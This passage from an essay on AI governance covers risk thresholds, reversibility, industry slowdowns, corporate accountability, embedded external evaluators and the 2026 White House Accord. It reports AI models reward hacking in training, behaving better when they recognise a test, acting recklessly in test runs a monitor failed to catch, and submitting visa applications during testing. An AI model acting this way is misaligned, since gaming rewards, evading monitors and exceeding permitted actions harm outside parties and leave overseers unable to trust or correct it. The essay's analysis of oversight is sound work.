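The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's findings are evidence against the models having had plans of their own, but people can lose control of a system that has no such plans. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic did not discover the earliest incident, from January, until August. That is a loss of control in the ordinary sense, though a properly sealed test would have prevented it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to seal and check each environment, state what is off limits, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. In October, The Canadian Press reported in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless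 changes are made* (2026) that an international group of scientists was still calling for better containment.

A steward should treat it as a failure whenever a developer learns about its model's behavior from old records or from the people the model harmed.

### Setting the level of risk at which work stops

A developer should set its limit before it builds a system, because afterwards it will have strong reasons to call the risk acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a probability of a given amount of harm, which is what people care about but is by far the hardest of the three to estimate.

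Other dangerous industries use risk thresholds. Suppose society decided to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe, and five developers shared this allowance equally. Each could then impose a risk of about 1 in 50,000 a year.

| | Yearly risk, unless stated |
|---|---|
| American airliners: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
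| British nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| The imagined AI allowance, all developers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| The imagined AI allowance, each of five developers | 1 in 50,000 |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years | about 1 in 48 |

Allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year would be lenient. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person would face the same chance of dying from it each year, which is the level at which British regulators start to call the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable. The expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year. Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. For an event that kills 1,000, the highest acceptable chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

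Experts nevertheless put the actual risk far above this allowance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to assess 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments had taken cost-effective precautions. They still gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years. That is more than about 2% a year, or some 200 times the whole allowance. The study notes that biases may inflate these estimates, but they would have to be some 200 times too high for even one of the five risks to fit within the allowance.

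Dividing the allowance is also hard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and an equal split would give each of them 1 in 120,000. Each newcomer would shrink the others' shares, so someone would need the authority to reduce existing developers' allowances or turn the newcomer away.

We would have to watch one developer operate for about 150,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 1 in 50,000 a year. Testing is faster, but a model that behaves perfectly in 150 test runs could still have a failure rate of up to 2%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of situations the testers thought of. Even a model that failed once in a million tasks would fail a thousand times a year if people gave it a billion tasks a year.

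Nuclear engineers get around this problem by tracing the chain of failures that would lead to an accident and calculating its probability from the probability of each failure. An AI developer could try the same with three safeguards that each fail one time in 40. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 64,000 (40 × 40 × 40), which is within the limit. But if a single flaw defeats all three one time in 1,000, they fail together at least that often. The Mythos 5 case contained this kind of flaw, because the same reasoning misled both the model and the monitor.

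Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce whatever estimate it needs.

The burden of proof matters more than the exact risk threshold. Every frontier developer would have to stop today if it had to show that its risk is below 1 in 50,000, but none would ever have to stop if they could continue until someone showed that the risk is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a middle course: regulators set risk thresholds, and developers use them to choose sensible capability thresholds, so that risk estimates inform the decision to stop but don't determine it.

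Developers currently rely on capability thresholds. Some halt a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while others add security. Ziosi and colleagues find that the thresholds vary between companies and often lack the safety margin that European guidance requires. The wording can also weaken a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company can't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already offers the same help, the new model doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so two developers could each cite the other's equally dangerous model as a reason not to stop.

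In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the limits alone. A limit has failed if a company raises it just as a model is about to reach it, or if the company's estimates always come out slightly below it.

### Steps that people can reverse

A developer can release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It can no longer withdraw the model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can copy them.

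Developers can also reverse parts of training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of work on Mythos Preview after the model began winning rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises. Both steps were less disruptive than recalling a finished model would have been.

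Much less is known about how companies use new models internally, though the most capable systems are often used there first. Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of Anthropic, gives a rare description in *Import AI 458*. He returned from three months of parental leave to find that some colleagues no longer wrote code and instead managed and checked the work of AI systems. One of the company's largest tasks was to work out how people could get out of the systems' way. Handing over work like this is easy to undo for a while, but it becomes harder as people forget how to do the work and the organisation restructures itself around the systems.

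A hospital or ministry can check whether it could still return to working without an AI system by turning the system off for a day. If everyone there thinks the trial is too risky to attempt, the institution probably can't go back.

### Power, benefits and absent people

Several of the ways AI could cause permanent harm involve a small group controlling the best systems. To prevent this, MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the most capable models. This makes the risk limit harder to meet, because having more developers creates more opportunities for accidents and theft. A steward can reduce the conflict by spreading access and oversight more widely than the ability to build new models. Warning signs include a company keeping its best model for itself, or an official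 having sole control of AI systems.

Countries may need to agree on how to divide the benefits of AI before anyone knows who will have them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China each have a chance of reaching superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to either country than a 20% chance of everything, because the loser of an all-or-nothing race could lose its independence. Both should therefore prefer to sign a sharing agreement before either has won, since the winner would no longer have a reason to sign.

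Within countries, explosive growth could more than double average incomes and still leave most people behind if the gains go to the owners of capital. A steward should therefore worry if national output rises sharply while the typical household's income stays flat. Some companies already share benefits voluntarily, as Anthropic does by offering free access to 10,000 scientists, but they can withdraw that access at any time. Clark points out that computing power will be scarce for at least the next few years, so societies will have to decide whether to let the highest bidder have it or reserve some for uses that markets undervalue.

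People who haven't been born yet are the hardest to serve because they can't complain. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done since 2016 with a commissioner who can review policies and make recommendations but can't veto anything. It can also require longer forecasts, since a 12-month forecast would miss nearly everything that matters to someone born in 2050. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that counting only harm within 12 months of a decision would suit the business year but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

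AI systems might have interests that matter morally. Nobody knows how to tell whether they do, and the obvious ways of giving them political representation could go badly wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, for example, that if each AI had one vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win every election.

### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a steward with limited time can leave some of these problems to later AI, but they reject this as a general rule. The argument for leaving most of them is that if superintelligence is badly aligned, nothing else will matter, and if it is well aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. For each problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether capable and trustworthy AI will arrive before the problem does, whether the best chance to act will have passed by then, and whether the people who need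 the AI's help will be able and willing to use it.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly | AI may soon search so fast that today's effort adds little |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | People could take over with moderately capable AI, and would then control the better AI |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting the precedents now |
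| A Chinese–American agreement to share power | No | The winner of a race would have no reason to sign |
| Preparing officials to use AI advice | No | People and institutions learn slowly, even with excellent help |
| Governing other star systems | Yes, if nobody sets off first | An agreement to wait would leave time to think |

The last row shows that putting a problem off may take work. If one country sends out probes that claim whole star systems, no later adviser can easily undo those claims, so people have to agree beforehand that nobody will go yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new space agreements by around 2027, and the last major one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

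Their test is useful, but almost everything can look urgent under it. It is also in some tension with MacAskill's older argument that we should often leave decisions to people in the future because they will know more than we do. A rule written in 2027 by people who barely understand AI could last as long as the space treaty and be wrong the whole time. Early rules are therefore safest when they protect people's ability to choose later, for instance by preventing a coup or by expiring after ten years unless legislators renew them. We have much less reason to decide now what rights digital minds should have in 2100.

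### Slowing down

Most of these tasks would be easier with more time, which many people in the industry wanted by the summer of 2026. On 28 July employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for American help in building the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. It doesn't commit its signatories to slowing down. The programmer Simon Willison lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the 1,324 people who signed.

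Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI labs hesitate to slow down: no single company thinks it can do so alone. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

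Clark made the same point in a lecture at Oxford in May. He said it would probably be good to slow AI "elegantly" and give humanity more time, if that were possible. But there is no coordinated global slowdown, so companies and countries keep racing, and their rivalry draws attention away from the dangers to humanity as a whole. Clark has an interest in this conclusion because he helps run one of the racing companies, but the description is accurate. He also asked for the missing coordination by signing the July statement.

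*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies in a race, and its starting figures illustrate how much coordination could reduce the danger. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if every company goes at full speed and about 40% if a government caps each company's risk. If the three contribute equally to the danger, each has a 63% chance of not causing a catastrophe at full speed, because 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 gives the 25% chance that none of them does. Under the cap, each company's chance of not causing one rises to about 84%.

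| Companies that accept the cap | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One | 67% |
| Two | 55% |
| All three | 40% |

If only one company is careful, it does some good but falls behind the others. The benefit also grows with each company that joins, so a promise to slow down if the others do is more valuable than slowing down alone.

Companies can pause some training briefly on their own, so the claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. Anthropic stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Most of the training has since resumed. These pauses suggest that a company can slow particular kinds of work for weeks without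 falling behind competitors, but they don't show that it could delay a whole generation of models for a year.

Anthropic now says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to set its pace as soon as possible. A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asks developers to negotiate one immediately, without waiting for the law, and to let third parties check it. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) says companies must use the extra time to install serious preventive controls. Anthropic's freeze in April is a good precedent, because the company used the month to find and fix faulty training exercises.

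### Which decisions people should keep

The dispute is about decisions that steer a society. People already leave many other decisions to machines, and nobody wants a public debate about every change to a computer program. But Marshall (2026) warns in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across the world could soon pass from humans to machines.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found after moving to San Francisco that many people there regard "handover", the outcome that Alexandr Wang warned against, as one of the better possibilities. Under handover, humanity would survive in comfort while a benevolent AI chose its direction. One employee of a leading developer told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

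Teslo objects that most of humanity has never consented to such a regime, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under it. It is also unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Teslo also fears that people would no longer be useful to one another, so that even a kind and wealthy world might preserve little of what they love about being human.

The best-known case for handing control to AI comes from the essayist Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. This view is understandable, because human governments start wars and ignore good advice, and keeping people in charge may in practice mean keeping a few powerful people in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more modest case for AI advisers, which could predict the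 effects of policies and catch disastrous mistakes.

Speed is another reason to hand decisions over to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government that insisted on human judgement might lose to one that didn't.

Alexander's argument depends on being able to tell that an AI is fully aligned, and the incidents of 2026 show that we are far from being able to do this. Anthropic's researchers had the complete records of a few runs by a model they had built, and they still revised their account of why it acted that way. Even if somebody solved this problem, Teslo's point about consent would remain. An adviser who takes over a competent adult's savings without asking has wronged that person, even if the investments do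 well. A majority could vote for handover, but their grandchildren might be unable to reverse the decision.

It therefore makes sense to sort decisions by whether people can reverse them. A city can let AI run its traffic lights and return to the old system if the results are bad. People should keep the decisions to start a war, remove a government, give AI systems new powers or change the goals those systems pursue, because a mistake in any of these could destroy the means of correcting it. AI can still advise on all of them. If decisions come too fast for human judgement, rivals share an interest in slowing the process down, much as nuclear powers have set up hotlines to gain time in a crisis.

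Keeping a decision in human hands also has to mean more than having a person sign it. An official who must approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. It would be better for that official to set the rules, examine a random sample closely and have the power to suspend the system. If the official almost never rejects a recommendation, the system may be excellent, or nobody may really be checking. A supervisor can find out which by slipping in a few recommendations known to be wrong.

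## How AI companies can be made to answer for their choices

A supervisor can test an official by giving them wrong recommendations, because the official works for the supervisor. It is less clear who could test the people who run a frontier AI developer in this way.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament or a company's board. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, which judges the explanation, and the actor may face consequences.

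Some forums that people answer to are less tangible, such as God, a person's conscience and the general public (Bovens, 2005). AI companies often say that they answer to humanity, which is a forum of this kind. But humanity can't demand a document or dismiss a chief executive, so a company that answers only to humanity decides for itself how well it has done.

Five questions follow from the definition:

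1. Who answers?
2. To whom?
3. For what?
4. By what standard?
5. With what consequences?

A restaurant owner answers to the city's health inspector for the state of the kitchen. The inspector judges it by a published hygiene code and can close the restaurant. If any of these elements is missing, the others achieve little. An inspector without a code can only offer an opinion, and owners can ignore an inspector who has no power to close a kitchen. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that consequences can also be rewards. For instance, an AI developer with a good report might win a government contract.

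### Many hands

In a large organisation it can be hard even to identify who should answer for a decision, because so many people contribute to it that nobody seems responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. One team trains a model, another tests it, a third builds the safeguards, and executives approve the release after reading summaries. The testing incidents of 2026 required a network mistake, a wrong instruction, a reckless model and a weak monitor, and probably nobody was in charge of all four. Everyone involved can truthfully say that their own part would have done no harm by itself.

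Each way of assigning responsibility for an AI company's choices has a drawback. A court can fine the whole company, but the shareholders pay and the people who made the decision may have left. The chief executive can take the blame for everything, but that includes things no chief executive could have known. Blaming each person for their own contribution is fairest, but it requires detailed records, which the company keeps.

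Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each main part of the business, and regulators can fine that manager personally. An AI developer could do something similar without waiting for a law, by naming one person who must approve each release in writing and give reasons. If a release went badly, outsiders would at least know whom to question first.

Outside reviewers can make the problem worse. A company can truthfully say that independent experts examined its model even if those experts say they saw only what the company showed them, in which case nobody has vouched for the model as a whole.

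### Trusts, foundations and safety frameworks

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In 2023 it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. Executives would then answer to a board mostly chosen by people who don't profit when the company moves faster.

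The Trust is weaker than this sounds. The trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public can't. The Trust's main power is to choose directors, so it could stop a release only indirectly, by appointing people willing to overrule the chief executive. Its standard, the long-term benefit of humanity, is also so broad that trustees could use it to defend almost any decision.

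Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. OpenAI agreed to these terms in talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states.

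The restructuring also left the Foundation owning about a quarter of the company, so it grows richer when the company does. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in overseeing the company they were largely questioning themselves.

OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, over doubts about his candour. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan in the magazine Noema, recounts that employees threatened to leave in large numbers and that Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who went with him. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. They had barely explained their decision in public, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. A cautious conclusion is that the right to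 dismiss someone gives a board little power if staff and funders can follow that person. O'Sullivan goes further and concludes that the affair was about profit and never about saving humanity.

Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set their capability thresholds, are supposed to supply the missing standard, but each company writes its own and can change it. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less when a rival has none, but it also lets the least careful company influence everyone's standard.

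The company usually also decides whether it has reached its own threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR has shown how much can depend on that judgement. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests. More importantly, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

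| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers** | Anthropic's directors | OpenAI's directors and executives | The company as a whole |
| **To whom** | Trustees who choose their successors | The Foundation's board and its safety committee | Mostly the company itself, and readers |
| **For what** | Running the company | Running the company, and the safety of its models | Dangerous abilities and safeguards |
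| **By what standard** | Humanity's long-term benefit | The Foundation's mission, with safety first on safety questions | Thresholds that the company wrote |
| **With what consequences** | Trustees can replace directors | The Foundation can replace directors, and the committee can halt a release | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the promise binding |

### Evaluators inside the companies

All three arrangements leave outsiders dependent on what the company tells them. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss so much. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use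 of a model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Developers also used to control what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications to protect secrets and check facts. Its sample contract clauses treat the contract's own terms as confidential. Anthropic could also have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR. The company let them publish without redactions, but readers could not know whether it would have done the same for a harsher review.

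In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that several developers signed that month, also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; Transluce, which studies how models behave more generally; and Goodfire,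 which studies the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to an agreed topic. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| **Talking to staff** | Part of the promise of employee-like access | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees who lack prior approval |
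| **Publication** | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out |
| **Disclosing limits** | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can say the same |
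| **Stopping a release** | No such power announced | No such power announced, but a committee that has it receives Transluce's full findings |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks with a handful of models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and can read transcripts from earlier training and testing. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six investigates whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

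The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a serious gap, since a company's most capable systems are often the ones it hasn't released. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. So if an engineer gave Apollo a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

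Critics noticed that the programme differed from what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

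OpenAI's terms do have one advantage, which is that Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions. Because the committee can halt a release, showing it limited evidence could, in some cases, achieve more than showing excellent evidence only to the public. But this works only if the committee is willing to act, and there is little public record by which to judge whether it is.

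### What METR has found so far

METR's work at Anthropic gives the best evidence of what such access can do. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

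Anthropic's public statement was not false, and the company wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public version would have left a reader more reassured than Anthropic was. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this without seeing both versions.

The public still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason because publishing methods for faster AI research would make the race worse. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much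 they are taking on trust, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

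Gyges was writing in September, before METR's November reviews, which are some evidence against the first charge because they embarrassed the company on a subject it cares about. A friendly evaluator could still be too gentle without anyone noticing. The point about revocation is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access if it disliked a report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore fails on the point that matters most.

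### The case for leaving much to developers

Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. To learn how dangerous its open-weight models could become if misused, OpenAI retrained them to be as harmful as possible. Few organisations outside the leading companies have the equipment or skill to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods rather than repeat the work. They found gaps, and OpenAI changed the procedure. It also published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. An outside body that could give orders but lacked the developer's knowledge might have asked for the wrong test.

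AI companies can also respond to problems faster than regulators. An engineer who sees a model misbehaving can stop a training run the same afternoon, whereas a regulator may need months to learn that the run exists. Rules written for last year's models can require work that no longer protects anyone.

The need for secrecy also supports this view. Full openness would help thieves and rivals, so some information has to stay with a few people. A company could reasonably prefer a review by six evaluators who see nearly everything to a public hearing where nobody can discuss the important parts.

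These are good reasons to let developers run the tests and make urgent decisions to stop, but weaker reasons to let them decide when to go ahead. How often a safeguard fails is a technical question, but engineers have no special knowledge of how much risk to impose on other people. Nuclear operators don't license their own reactors, even though they know them better than any inspector does.

### Profit and the language of mission

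Developers also gain from releasing a model despite the risks. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would earn a company $10 billion and carry a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless other people gain at least $10 billion from it. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It comes out $5 billion ahead on average, even if the courts would make it pay everything it has. This incentive can influence executives who are neither greedy nor dishonest, by making them slightly readier to believe evidence that the model is safe.

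O'Sullivan thinks the way these companies talk makes the problem worse. Their leaders warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity, say that someone will build it anyway, and conclude that the most responsible people should build it first. They then present themselves as those people. Each company can point to a less careful rival, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". Compared with the survival of the species, ordinary regulation seems petty and public debate a luxury. O'Sullivan argues that safety teams give the companies moral cover, because criticizing a company's business seems misplaced when its staff are trying to save the world.

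He adds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. His examples include warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who view images of abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. In his view, the developers are self-appointed stewards, and a frightening story about the future has helped them take on that role.

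One reply is that a claim can be true even if it profits the people who make it. Many people who warn about superintelligence have no financial stake in it, and thousands have signed appeals to stop its development. O'Sullivan says the story requires minimal regulation, but in July more than a thousand people who work at the leading companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI down. A cynic could answer that established companies often like rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

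Parts of his case are also out of date. He wrote that human-level AI has seemed a couple of decades away since the mid-twentieth century, and treated this as a reason for suspicion. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do. His dismissal of superintelligence as distant speculation was easier to accept in December 2025 than it is a year later.

But his objection to the developers' authority doesn't depend on that dismissal, because if superintelligence is near and dangerous, it matters even more who controls it. He proposes that developers show a system is safe before they deploy it, that countries agree on limits to the most dangerous research, and that citizens' assemblies have real authority over contentious uses. Many people who fear extinction want much the same. The developers' best reply is that they never claimed a right to rule and are asking others to share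 the burden. That reply becomes more convincing as they hand over powers they can't take back.

### Signs that an arrangement is for show

An outsider can't read a company's intentions but can look for these signs:

- Nobody can name a decision that the arrangement changed. A delayed release would be good evidence, and so would a corrected report.
- Evaluators can't say what the company kept from them. OpenAI's newer terms are a real improvement here on its 2025 contract clauses.
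- The agreed topic leaves out the most capable models, or lets evaluators study them but not report on them.
- Employees can't approach evaluators without the company finding out. People who fear for their jobs will then keep their worries to themselves.
- The company's public account is regularly more comforting than its private one.
- The company always uses its chance to respond before publication to present the problem as solved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before they come out. This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a misleading safety claim.
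- A board or committee has the power to halt a release but has never said what would make it do so.
- Pilots stay pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will show whether access is really growing.
- The company can end the arrangement as soon as it becomes inconvenient. METR's place at Anthropic has this weakness. The Foundation's control of OpenAI has less of it, because the company would first have to deal with two state attorneys general.

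## What governments, international bodies and the public should decide

A government can order an AI developer to hand over documents, fine it or shut it down. Outside evaluators have no such powers, and a developer can send them away. But a government that steers AI must itself be accountable, and some of the people it affects live abroad or haven't been born yet.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI.

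*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should confirm that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls independently. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

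The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company made a weaker promise about its board committee, which it "will aim" to have meet by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

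The deadlines are in an odd order, because auditors could arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. If they help write those standards, they will later be judging their own work.

The five questions of accountability show how little the government does under the Accord. The company answers to its own board for controls that the company designs, judged by standards that the company writes, and the board chooses the consequences. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

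The Accord is still better than nothing. Outsiders now have dates they can check six companies against, and directors who receive the auditors' reports will find it hard to claim they weren't told what the auditors found. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

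The task force's most useful project may be a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and misbehaving models. A reported incident had already shown the need for one. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman says that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders told companies afterwards that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they didn't state a penalty, which makes it hard for companies to plan.

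Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Clayton used to run the SEC, so he knows how self-regulation under a government regulator differs from self-regulation alone. An AI standards body would be comparable only if it had the same supervision.

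### What laws and courts can compel

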